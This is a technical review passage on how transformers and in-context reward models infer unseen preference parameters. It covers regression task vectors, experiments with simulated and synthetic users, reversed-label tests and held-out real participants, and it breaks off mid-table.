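Several papers from 2026 examine what happens inside transformers when they are given an unseen task. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained models on regression with six features. Three weight vectors accounted for 90% of the training prompts, and a varying number of rarer ones shared the other 10%.

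They found two mechanisms in the same model. For the common weight vectors, the model's internal state is close to a weighted average of stored patterns, one per vector, with weights that track the Bayesian posterior. The restricted prior is thus built into the internal state, since an average of stored patterns cannot represent a vector far from all of them. For unseen vectors, models trained with enough variety rely on internal directions nearly perpendicular to those patterns, which carry statistics computed from the examples in the prompt. In regression, the relevant statistic is the least-squares solution with a ridge penalty.

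To test whether the model used these two mechanisms, Yan and colleagues disabled each in turn. Disabling the stored patterns removed 84% of the benefit of examples on common vectors and none of the benefit on unseen ones. Disabling the perpendicular directions removed 85% of the benefit on unseen vectors and 3% on common ones. They observed a similar geometry in 12 pretrained language models but did not repeat the interventions in them.

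The division may not always be this clear. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies models that predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. It reports that a component which recognises stored tasks can also generalise to new ones, depending on its capacity and the variety of training tasks.

More training data can make a model switch from the general procedure back to the stored tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when this happens for texts that each come from one of D topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities over K words. The model can learn a general rule that predicts words from how often they have already occurred in the text, and the amount of training data this takes does not depend on D. Storing the topics becomes possible once the training texts contain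 more than about D × K words in total.

When there are many topics, a transformer therefore learns the general rule first. As the training set grows past D × K words, its predictions for the training topics keep improving while those for new topics get worse, even though both sets of topics come from the same distribution. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this loss of generality is inevitable with enough data, unless something such as a limit on parameters or training time prevents it.

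D × K words is K words per topic. The equivalent in preference data would be the number of choices per person relative to the number of features. If preference data works the same way, asking the same raters for more choices would eventually make a model worse at adapting to new people, while recruiting more raters would not. Yan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they added more rare weight vectors but kept the amount of data for each one constant, the shift to the general procedure disappeared over the range they could test.

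The training loss does not show whether a model is specialising to its training tasks or learning to generalise to new ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, but the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls when there are 100. Shared structure among the training tasks can also encourage specialisation. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds that exploiting a shared low-dimensional structure, as low-rank reward models do, improves performance on the training distribution but reduces robustness outside it.

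### From regression to binary choices

The same failure outside the span occurs with preferences. For Gaussian features, if a population's parameters span only a few directions, its summaries μ(θ) span equally few, so training provides no information about how to decode the other directions.

The success inside the span does not carry over to the one-layer model. In regression, the summary is linear in w, so a decoder that is right for two people is right for every mixture of them. In the earlier population, a small version of Kwon and colleagues' two groups, half the people care strongly about detail and half care mildly about warmth. If the layer were trained on long regression prompts from that population, it would correctly infer the weights of a new person who cares about both. It fails to do this when trained on choices. Sun and colleagues' response-time method makes the summary linear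 again, which restores the regression result.

The argument about restricted priors applies unchanged to choices because it uses only Bayes' rule. In the earlier population with only θ = 1 and θ = −1, even an ideal Bayesian would treat a new person with θ = 3 as having θ = 1, and predict 73% instead of the true 95%.

Trained transformers overcome this limit in regression, but it is less certain that they can do so when learning from choices. Goddard and colleagues ran a version with binary labels, in which the change from specialised to general models occurred near 135°. They call the task logistic regression, but the label is always the sign of wᵀx, so the simulated people never make an inconsistent choice. All the weight vectors also have length 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a transformer can infer unseen directions from binary labels, but it doesn't test whether a transformer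 can infer preference strength.

Real choices are noisier than the outputs in regression. With ten independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and a θ of length 1, logistic regression on 50 Bradley–Terry choices has an expected squared error in θ of about 1, which is no better than always guessing θ = 0. Least squares on 50 of Goddard and colleagues' noisy outputs has an error of about 0.06. Knowing what most people want therefore still helps a great deal after 50 choices, which gives a specialised model a much larger advantage during training than it would have in regression. The 120° threshold and the figure of 99 examples come from regression, and a reward model may need both a more varied population and longer prompts.

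## Experiments with simulated people

Simulations can test how well a model infers unseen reward parameters from noisy choices. Researchers pick a θ, generate the choices that a person with that θ would make, and compare the model's predictions with the truth. They also control where θ lies relative to the training population. Sun and colleagues tested a type from outside that population, while most other simulations test new draws from it or mixtures of its types.

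### Two training clusters and a third for the test

Sun and colleagues drew the reward parameters of the training types from two Gaussian clusters and those of the new type from a third cluster, away from the other two. For each comparison, they sampled the features of two options and ran the drift-diffusion process K times, once for each simulated person of the type. They trained the one-layer linear-attention model from their theory and a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Each model learned either from choices alone or from choices with response times. The table shows how often the models predicted the right choice.

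| Model | Input | Training clusters | New cluster | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% | −15.3 |
| GPT-2 | Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% | −23.1 |
| Linear attention | Choices and response times | 87.8% | 89.1% | +1.3 |
| GPT-2 | Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% | −3.0 |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-2 with choices only lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when it met the new cluster.

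If the features are Gaussian with equal variances and no correlations, and a prediction counts as right when it favours the better option, the error rate is the angle between the estimated and true θ divided by 180°. Under these assumptions, these accuracies imply that with choices only, linear attention's estimate of θ was off by an average of 12° for the training clusters and 39° for the new one, and GPT-2's by 14° and 55°. With response times, all four averages are between 17° and 23°.

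The paper does not give the number of features, the number of demonstrations, the value of K or the variation between runs for this experiment. The small changes in the last two rows may therefore be noise. It also does not give the clusters' positions, so the new type could lie between the training clusters, beyond them or opposite them. The new type is probably within the span of the training parameters, because Gaussian clusters normally vary in every direction.

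### Why linear attention predicted the wrong choices

Sun and colleagues' theory does not predict the drop, although they describe it as consistent with the theory. Their linear-decoder theorem concerns probabilities, so the extra wrong choices mean the model also misjudged the direction of the new type's θ.

Training on two clusters can cause such an error, because people near the centre of a cluster have strong preferences in one direction and weaker ones in the others. In the earlier example with detail and warmth, the estimate of (2.0, 0.8) for a person at (1, 1) is off by 23°. With Gaussian features, the model would then rank 13% of pairs wrongly, even with unlimited demonstrations. This could account for most of the 15-point drop.

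With Gaussian features, a wider training population in which the strength of preferences is unrelated to their direction would prevent it.

### Why GPT-2 did worse

GPT-2 is not limited to a linear decoder, yet its accuracy fell further. Sun and colleagues argue that because both models failed, the cause is the limited information in choices rather than the models' capacity. But enough choices do determine θ, and a lack of information would not explain why the more flexible model lost more accuracy. Narrow training is a better explanation. GPT-2 had enough capacity to learn that people come from two clusters, and it may have relied on this even for people outside those clusters.

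Unlike the caps in Goddard and colleagues' regression experiments, the Gaussian clusters have no sharp edge. Every θ therefore has some prior probability, so even an ideal Bayesian predictor would eventually infer the new type, but it might need many more demonstrations than a person provides.

Suppose the training types' weights on warmth follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and a new person has a weight of 3. The person answers 16 questions, and one option in each question has one more unit of warmth than the other. The table shows the most probable weight under Bayes' rule when the answers occur at their expected frequencies and take their average times. It also shows the result when ten people with the same θ answer each question.

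| People per question | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With one person per question, the estimate stays far below 3 whether or not the predictor has response times. Using ten people per question improves the estimate much more than adding response times does. Sun and colleagues do not say whether their choices-only models also received K answers to each question. If the models received only one, some of the improvement that Sun and colleagues attribute to response times may come from the additional choices.

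Training GPT-2 on choices from a much wider range of types would help separate the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues report no such run. If its accuracy on the third cluster matched its accuracy on familiar types, narrow training would be the main cause. If a large gap remained, that would support Sun and colleagues' explanation. Fitting logistic regression to the same demonstrations would take less compute, because it does not use the training population. Its accuracy would show how well the new type's choices can be predicted from those demonstrations alone.

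### What response times cost

Using response times reduced accuracy on the training clusters by 5.8 points for linear attention and 2.0 points for GPT-2. This may be because the training loss, the squared error in z/t, depends heavily on errors for pairs answered very quickly. Reducing those errors barely improves accuracy if the model already predicts the right choice on those pairs.

The ratio is also noisier than the choice when preferences are weak. In that case, under the drift-diffusion model with K = 1, a summary built from ratios needs about 1.8 times as many demonstrations to be as precise as one built from choices. This disadvantage disappears as K grows.

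Whether response times are worth using depends on how many users are unlike the training population. At these accuracies, response times improve overall accuracy for linear attention if more than about 35% of users resemble the new cluster, and for GPT-2 if more than about 10% do.

### Recognising a type seen in training

Some simulations test adaptation only to reward parameters seen in training. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, trained a reward model that averages its encodings of a user's choices into one summary and uses that summary to score new options. In their synthetic experiment, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, and two equally common types of user appear in both training and testing. Both types prefer larger numbers up to 0.5. Above 0.5, one type still prefers larger numbers and the other prefers smaller ones.

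The two types disagree on half of all random pairs, so a model that does not know the user's type can predict at most 75% of choices. Because the simulated users never make mistakes, a single choice on which the types disagree reveals the user's type. The chance of seeing no such choice halves with each demonstration, which gives the best possible accuracy in the last column.

| Demonstrations | Model's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
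|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The model needed three demonstrations to do about as well as an ideal predictor would with one. A model that could only choose between two stored reward functions could also reach its final score of 97.2%, so the experiment provides no evidence about a third type.

### A mixture of three training groups

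Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested an unseen parameter in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*. Their Preference Pretrained Transformer chooses responses directly instead of scoring them. They trained it with the user's earlier choices in the input, using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour preferred responses without fitting a separate reward model.

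The simulated users belonged to three groups, each with its own ranking of four possible responses. Lau and colleagues trained the model on all three groups, then tested it on users from each group and on one new user whose reward was a randomly weighted average of the three groups' rewards. The new user's θ therefore lay between the training parameters, like that of the person at (1, 0), who falls between two clusters.

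The comparison method, Personalized Soups, trained a separate transformer for each group and then chose, from 100 blends of the three, the one that best fitted the user's choices. Over 15 turns, the Preference Pretrained Transformer earned more reward than this method for all three groups and for the mixed user. Its reward rose as it saw more choices. The training loss treated every user as a member of one of the three groups, so handling the mixed user required some generalisation.

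How much the test on a mixed user required of the model depends on the weights of the mixture. Suppose one group gives the four responses rewards of 7, 5, 1 and 3, and another gives them 1, 5, 7 and 3. An equal mixture gives 4, 5, 4 and 3, so the mixed user prefers the second response, which is neither group's favourite. But a user who is 90% the first group ranks the responses exactly as that group does, so a model could succeed by recognising the group. Lau and colleagues do not report the weights of their mixed user.

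The test questions also came from the training set, and the model was a small six-layer transformer. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept. The result is early evidence that a transformer can adapt to a mixture of the training groups' preferences. The experiment did not test preferences stronger than those of the training groups or outside their span.

### New people from a broad population

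In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to make decisions from preference data, an approach they call in-context preference-based reinforcement learning. They assume that test and training tasks come from the same distribution.

The simplest experiment closely matches the linear reward model. There are 20 options with ten features each, and a simulated person's reward for an option is φᵀθ, where φ here is the option's own features. Each θ comes from a Gaussian distribution in which every direction is equally likely. The transformer was trained on 100,000 sets of comparisons, each generated with its own θ, and was then tested on finding the best option for a new person whose θ came from the same distribution.

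This is a new draw from the training population, but that population is much broader than Sun and colleagues' two clusters. It includes opposite tastes and every mixture, so it covers a far wider range of directions than transformers needed in the regression experiments. The transformer found good options much faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong standard algorithm for learning from comparisons.

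However, the transformer had a large advantage. The simulated people pick the better of two random options only about 59% of the time. Even 200 comparisons provide only about as much information about each weight as the population distribution does. The transformer could learn both that distribution and the options' features in training, while Double Thompson Sampling estimates each pair's win rate separately. Twenty options make 190 pairs, so 200 comparisons allow about one per pair. Logistic regression with a penalty matched to the population would have been a harder baseline to beat.

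Dong and colleagues also trained the transformer on comparisons between random pairs and tested it on pairs selected by other rules, including Double Thompson Sampling. It still performed well. This suggests that a deeper transformer can cope with some changes in the demonstrations that would mislead a fixed linear decoder, although the 20 options were the same in training and testing.

In two further experiments, the unseen parameter was the location of a goal. In DarkRoom, an agent has to find a hidden goal on a 10 × 10 grid. The researchers trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20, so almost every test goal was next to a training goal. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, they trained an arm to reach 45 target positions and tested it on five others from the same region. Simulated raters compared pairs of actions or pairs of whole attempts, and the noise in their choices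 followed the Bradley–Terry model.

With comparisons of single actions, the transformer trained only on preferences matched a reward-trained transformer in DarkRoom when given high-quality demonstrations, and did worse otherwise. In Meta-World, it consistently beat the reward-trained model. These results show that preferences can guide a transformer to goals that lie between the training goals. Testing extrapolation would require goals outside the training region.

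### Varied goals or more labels per goal

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, infer rewards from behaviour instead of choices. They train a model on many tasks with known rewards to predict the reward of various states from a simulated person's behaviour in each task. For a new task, they train a robot policy on the predicted rewards. In their Meta-World experiments, the new tasks have goals drawn at random from the same box-shaped region as the training goals, so the unseen parameters are again new draws from the training population.

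The simulated person's behaviour can be misleading if taken literally. In one experiment, the person only gestured towards where the robot should put an object, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means at the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards.

In a harder test, the simulated person moved the arm in a circle around the mirror image of the goal, on the opposite side of the region. Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of reward labels per task. In preference data, these roughly correspond to the number of people and the number of answers each person gives.

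| Training tasks | Labels per task | Total labels | Reaching a target | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 12,800,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True rewards | | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

For reaching, using 16 times as many tasks gave a better result with less than a sixth of the labels. The scores for picking and placing suggest the same pattern but are too uncertain to confirm it. These results support recruiting more people over asking the same people more questions, at least for adapting to new members of the same population.

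Knowing the form of the reward also reduced the training needed. In a variant of the method, the model predicted only the goal's coordinates, and a ready-made controller moved the robot there. With just 80 training tasks, this variant scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for picking and placing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the controller cannot exploit small errors in an inferred reward as a policy trained on that reward can. Such exploitation was a common cause of failure when the labelled states did not cover everything the robot might try.

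Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and a flexible enough model, the inferred reward converges to the average reward under the Bayesian posterior. The theorem applies only to behaviour that can occur in the training distribution, so it does not cover people from outside that distribution. Even the ideal model would never infer a goal outside the box used in training.

The theorem also requires people to express their goals in the same way during training and afterwards. A model trained on people who circle the mirror image of their goal learns to infer the goal by mirroring the point they circle. If a new person circled the goal itself, the model would probably place the goal on the opposite side, even if many people in training had the same goal.

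## Language-model reward models tested on constructed preferences

Experimenters cannot directly set a new person's θ for a reward model that reads text, because the model has learned its own features. Sun and colleagues' guarantee for response times covers any θ, but tests of language models have to use particular constructed preferences. Researchers construct these by reversing the labels of an existing dataset, mixing two standards, or describing an imaginary person and having another language model choose as that person would. What researchers can learn from such a test about unseen reward parameters depends on how the constructed preference relates to those in training.

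### Two outputs and a penalty

Hong and colleagues call their method variational in-context reward modelling. The model reads the demonstrations and one candidate answer at a time, and gives each answer two numbers, a utility u and a confidence s. For answers A and B it then computes

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1,

where softplus is a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one. The first quantity, μ, is the usual Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A. The second, τ, measures how firmly the model holds to it. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell- or slope-shaped curve over all possible values of the true probability z. One can think of it as a tally of τ votes, of which a share μ went to A.

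If the person chose A, the training loss is

−E[log z] + λ·KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

The first term rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability. The second penalizes it for moving away from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution over probabilities from 0% to 100%. In the main version, the penalty weight λ is a constant divided by the number of demonstrations N, so the model can move further from uniform as N grows.

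Theorem 3.2 gives the outputs that minimize the loss for a single comparison. The two terms of the loss combine into λ times the divergence between the model's Beta distribution and Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1), plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when the two distributions match. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the optimum is Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of 11/12, or 92%, and a concentration of 12. The uniform prior counts as one vote for each answer, and the label adds ten votes for the chosen one. The optimal gap between the two utilities is therefore log 11, or about 2.4. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no such optimum when every label for a pair agrees, because it keeps falling as the gap grows.

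The theorem assumes that the label is always the same, but the same algebra works when a person's choices vary. If someone picks A with probability p, the best mean is (1 + p/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), which lies between p and 50%.

| Reward difference | True chance of picking the better answer | Best prediction, weight 0.1 | Best prediction, weight 0.1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 95% |
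| 6 | 99.8% | 91% | 99.1% |

A fixed weight therefore understates strong preferences, much as the one-layer model did, but leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Dividing the weight by N almost removes this bias once there are 16 demonstrations.

The confidence output is less useful than its name suggests. At the optimum, τ equals 2 + 1/λ regardless of p, so an ideally trained model would output the same concentration for every comparison with the same number of demonstrations. A real network will not reach the optimum exactly, but the loss does not reward it for lowering its confidence when the demonstrations come from an unfamiliar kind of person.

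### Reversed labels

Hong and colleagues trained base models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on Skywork-Preferences, an ordinary dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and drew the demonstrations from the same dataset. They then tested the models on two sets of comparisons about safety and helpfulness, first with the original labels and then with every label reversed, so that the demonstrations favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer. With more demonstrations, the models increasingly followed the reversed labels, reaching an accuracy of up to 89%. A fixed reward model cannot do this because its ranking of the two answers never changes.

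This result is stronger than it may first appear, because the demonstrations and the query always followed the same ordinary standard in training. A model could therefore have done well by memorising that standard and ignoring the demonstrations.

The labels in RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers to chat, safety, coding and mathematics questions, follow the ordinary standard. A fixed Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% on it with no demonstrations, while the in-context model scored 60.5% with one demonstration, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A model that had stored the ordinary standard should have done well from the start, so this one seems to have learned a more general procedure, such as preferring answers that resemble the chosen ones, which predicts poorly when it has few examples. For a user with ordinary tastes, the in-context model with 64 demonstrations is only about as accurate as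 the fixed model with none.

On RM-Bench, the model's accuracy kept rising at 32 and 64 demonstrations, although it was trained with at most 16, so it did not deteriorate on long prompts as the GPT-2-style regression models had. Fixed reward models became slightly less accurate when given the same demonstrations, so in-context adaptation had to be trained. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, fell from 70.2% to 67.8% with 64 demonstrations.

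The learned procedure can also supply a reward for training another model. Hong and colleagues gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and used its scores to train a small language model on other problems. That model reached 53.8% on a standard test, compared with 51.4% when a fixed reward model supplied the scores and 50.4% when a program checked the answers. However, these gaps are small, and correctness is a familiar standard.

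### Mixed labels

Hong and colleagues tested whether the model responds in proportion to the fraction of demonstrations that are reversed, r, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The demonstrations were about safety, and the held-out pairs came from a game about moral dilemmas. For each r, they measured the share of held-out pairs on which the model followed the reversed standard, then averaged the gap between that share and r. The average gap fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. A model that ignored the demonstrations and picked the reversed answer half the time would have an average gap of 0.27.

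Hong and colleagues call this calibration, but the test counts the model's choices and ignores its probabilities. Suppose 30% of someone's labels are reversed at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this person has a weaker form of the ordinary preferences and picks the ordinary answer 70% of the time. A perfect predictor would assign that answer a 70% probability on every pair and so choose it every time, but the test gives full marks for choosing it on only 70% of pairs. Over all eleven values of r, this predictor would have an average gap of about 0.18, worse than the trained model. The measure suits demonstrations that describe a standard that changes from pair to pair. The low score is good evidence that the model's choices shift gradually with the demonstrations, but weak evidence that its probabilities are right for any one person.

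Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the penalty causes the gradual response. The table gives the average gap when the held-out pairs were also about safety.

| Training loss | 4 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Two outputs, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed penalty weight of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Weight of 0.1 divided by N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

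Without the penalty, additional demonstrations hardly helped. One plausible reason is that the penalty keeps differences in utility small, so the demonstrations can change the model's preference on some pairs before they change it on all of them.

Hong and colleagues also mixed demonstrations from two parts of RM-Bench, one in which a chatbot should answer harmless questions and one in which it should refuse harmful ones. Raising the share of one kind improved accuracy on that kind and reduced it on the other. With suitable mixtures, the reward model trained from Qwen3-4B did well on both. The two standards do not conflict, since most people want a chatbot to meet both. The mixture adjusts how readily the reward model favours refusals in general.

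### A familiar axis with a new sign

The training data included no one who prefers harmful answers, but it did include the difference between harmful and harmless answers, which any model trained on ordinary preferences has to detect. In the earlier example with detail and warmth, someone with this preference corresponds to (−1, 0), which is on the training line but on the other side of zero. The reversed-label test is therefore evidence of generalisation to one kind of unseen parameter. Mixed labels add points on the same line, between the ordinary standard and its opposite.

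The ordinary standard and its opposite are two ends of a line, so telling them apart takes very little information. If people are equally likely to hold either standard and follow theirs 95% of the time, a single choice identifies it with 95% probability. The model's accuracy nevertheless kept improving over many demonstrations, which suggests a strong bias towards the ordinary standard. Hong and colleagues did not test the harder case of a person whose parameters lie outside the span of the training parameters.

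### Models that read the examples but not the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the opposite result with smaller models. They trained in-context reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on simulated users, with four demonstrations per query. In the simplest dataset, one type of user prefers the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some demonstrations without changing any text. They kept only the swaps for which every simulated user consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the query.

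On average, the models changed only 14% of their initially correct predictions, when they should have changed all of them. The demonstrations did have some effect. On the simplest dataset, including them raised the smaller model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy was only 53%. All users' demonstrations came from one shared pool of 100 comparisons, so only the labels carried information about a user's type. The model had probably memorised which answer went with which set of examples. An instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

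Several things could explain the conflict with Hong and colleagues' result. Their models were at least three times as large and received up to 16 times as many demonstrations. It is also easier to tell a safe answer from a harmful one than to tell which of two good answers is more helpful and which is more honest. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* reports that off-the-shelf language models also struggle to infer a user's preferences from past feedback in the prompt. The 14% figure applies to small models and short prompts and does not set a limit on the method, but it shows that a model can be trained on demonstrations without learning to infer θ from them.

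Wang and colleagues' remedy makes the labels impossible to ignore. For each demonstration, a fixed formula adjusts a small set of the network's weights, moving them towards the internal representation of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. In a simplified network with one such layer, this changes the reward difference on a query by an amount proportional to

(Σ zφ)ᵀφ_q,

where φ is now the difference between two internal representations. The sum is the same summary of choices that the one-layer linear-attention model uses. Reversing every label reverses the whole adjustment, as Wang and colleagues prove. In their experiments, the share of predictions that changed rose from 14% to 78%, and the smaller model's accuracy on the simplest dataset rose from 53% to 75%. If the representations stay fixed, however, this summary also brings back the bias in preference strength.

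### Learning from thousands of synthetic users

Reversing the labels across a whole dataset tests only one or two standards. Singh and colleagues instead built a population of synthetic users and trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to adapt to any of them. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, across users. According to *One Adapts to Any*, it adapts the model that writes the answers and has no separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is high if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the original model.

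The preferred loss pushes the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards the same fixed target for every pair. If a user picks the first answer with probability p, the loss is lowest when the gap is (2p − 1) times the target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 2p − 1 equals tanh(φᵀθ/2), so even with perfect training the implicit reward flattens for strong preferences, though it still ranks each pair correctly. The method is therefore better suited to writing answers a user would like than to measuring how much they would like them.

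Singh and colleagues wanted their synthetic users to be both diverse and consistent. The aim of diversity came from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. Sampling repeatedly from one model gave answers that were too alike, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. They therefore asked for several viewpoints on each question and used several models to write answers from those viewpoints, which reduced the similarity to 0.71.

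Consistency was harder, because a short description of a person leaves most choices open. A persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to justify it. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders and discarded it if the order changed the outcome. The entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. This is roughly equivalent to a person picking their preferred answer 97% of the time instead of 66%.

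In the linear model, this refinement lengthens θ. It makes the users easier to learn from, but carries the same risk for less consistent people as overestimating their rationality. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much with one another, because meta-learning relies on tasks having something in common. This removes some of the users who would most resemble an outsider.

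### Users who combine two tastes

The clearest test of an unseen parameter used film, television and book reviews. Each training user had a single preference, for positive, negative, concise or verbose reviews. The new users, whom Singh and colleagues call interpolated, had two at once, such as concise and negative. GPT-4o read the user's description and judged whether the adapted model's review suited the user better than one from the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the adapted model's review, with eight demonstrations per user.

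| Method | Trained users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Original model given the demonstrations | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers only | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| Few-shot preference optimization | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| The same, with an inferred user description | 92.3% | 84.6% |

The method kept most of its advantage on new users. With eight demonstrations and no description, it scored 80.4% on users seen in training and 73.6% on new users, where an even split would be 50%. Four demonstrations did almost as well, at 78.4% and 71.3% respectively.

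In the last row, the model first writes a description of the user based on their choices, then answers with that description in its context. This probably helps with combinations of preferences because they are easy to express in words. A model that can describe one user as liking short reviews and another as liking harsh ones can also write "short and harsh", and it learned to follow such instructions long before it saw any preference data. The same method might work for preferences outside the span of the training users, but the experiment does not test this.

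The test covers only interpolation. If sentiment and length are the two features, the training users lie on the axes and the new users lie between them, like the 45° mixtures in the regression experiments, so the new users satisfy the span condition. The test could have covered extrapolation by including a user who wanted funny reviews, or one who cared about length far more than anyone in training.

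### 1,500 personas

Singh and colleagues' largest test covered general questions, such as requests for advice or recommendations. They generated 1,500 personas from combinations of age, location and gender, and held some out of training. On new questions from these held-out personas, GPT-4o rated the adapted model's answers above the original model's 82.6% of the time. With an inferred description of the persona, the figure was 90.3%, close to the original model's 90.9% when given the true description.

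Part of this success comes from writing answers that the personas liked in general, rather than from adapting to individuals. A model trained on the same kind of preferences but given no information about the user won 72.4% of comparisons. Adaptation with eight demonstrations raised the win rate about 10 percentage points above that baseline. With four demonstrations the method won 72.1%, no better than the baseline, and with one it won 65.7%.

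The near-tie with the true description is also weaker evidence of accurate inference than it seems. In one published example, the persona is a travel blogger who values long-term financial security and enjoys dark humour. The inferred description omits both traits and describes her as putting human connection above material wealth. Eight binary choices cannot convey a full biography, so answers based on only a rough idea of the user can evidently win these comparisons.

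Using all of the preference data for each persona, instead of a tenth of it, raised the win rate on held-out personas from 70.1% to 82.6%. More choices per training user can eventually make a model specialise in those users, but there was no sign of that here. Singh and colleagues did not vary the number of personas separately, so the result does not show whether it is better to collect more choices per person or recruit more people.

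The held-out personas came from the same generator as the training ones, so they are new draws from the same broad population. GPT-4o helped write the personas and also judged the answers, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of what such people want. A separate study with real participants addresses that concern. These win rates are also not comparable with the accuracies of reward models. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that methods that differed by 20 points in ranking accuracy produced answers of almost identical quality.

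### Borrowing the preferences of similar users

When a new user has made only a few choices, a model can infer the user's other preferences from information about similar people. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that does this explicitly. From a user's past choices, it generates a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the question at hand, then scores each answer against the criteria. Because the criteria are in words, they can change with the situation and include qualities such as philosophical depth that a fixed list of features would omit.

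The researchers grouped the inferred descriptions into 50 clusters, which they call prototypes. The model assigns a new user to the nearest prototype, finds the most similar known users there, and scores the answers again from those users' points of view. The final score is the average score based on the new user's own choices plus the average score based on the similar users, so the two count equally.

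The users most similar to an unusual user may still be quite different from them. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' comparisons of chatbots, the model was right 72.7% of the time when it used a user's own choices once. Sampling 16 sets of criteria for the same user raised accuracy to 73.9%, and adding eight similar users raised it to 75.9%. But accuracy fell to 72.6% with 16 similar users, and to 66.9% with eight similar users and none of the user's own criteria.

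Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to new users on LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions from online forums, after training only on other datasets. Each reward model saw three of a user's past interactions. Six language models answered the questions, and three language models judged the answers against criteria drawn from each user's own account of what they needed. The judges' scores served as the ground truth. In each of three subject areas, Spearman's correlation measured how closely the reward model's ranking of the six answering models matched the judges' ranking, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

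P-GenRM, with 8 billion parameters, averaged a correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters and 0.524 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. But with only six items, each correlation can change only in steps of about 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead of the largest model in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. A random ordering would match or beat P-GenRM's best result, 0.714, about 7% of the time.

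The ranking also pools all users within a subject area, so a reward model could do well by identifying which of the six language models generally writes better answers, without inferring anything about the person who asked. Accuracy on each new user's own choices would test adaptation more directly.

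## Tests on real people held out of training

Nobody knows a real person's θ, so researchers can only compare a model's predictions with the person's choices, or ask which of two answers the person likes better. A wrong prediction may come from a wrong estimate of θ, from a feature the model lacks, or from a choice the person would make differently next time. Researchers also usually don't know how much a held-out person differs from the people in training.

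### Choosing between risky foods

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-2 on choices from 42 people in an experiment that the psychologists Smith and Krajbich published in 2018. Each option was a pair of foods, and participants received one food at random from the pair they picked. Each participant answered 60 to 200 questions, and the experimenters recorded response times. Sun and colleagues grouped a small subset of the participants into a new human type and trained the model on the rest. The table shows the percentage of choices the model predicted correctly for each group, and the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

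| Demonstrations | Choices only: familiar | Held out | Gap | With response times: familiar | Held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6 | 58.1 | 2.5 | 63.3 | 60.5 | 2.8 |
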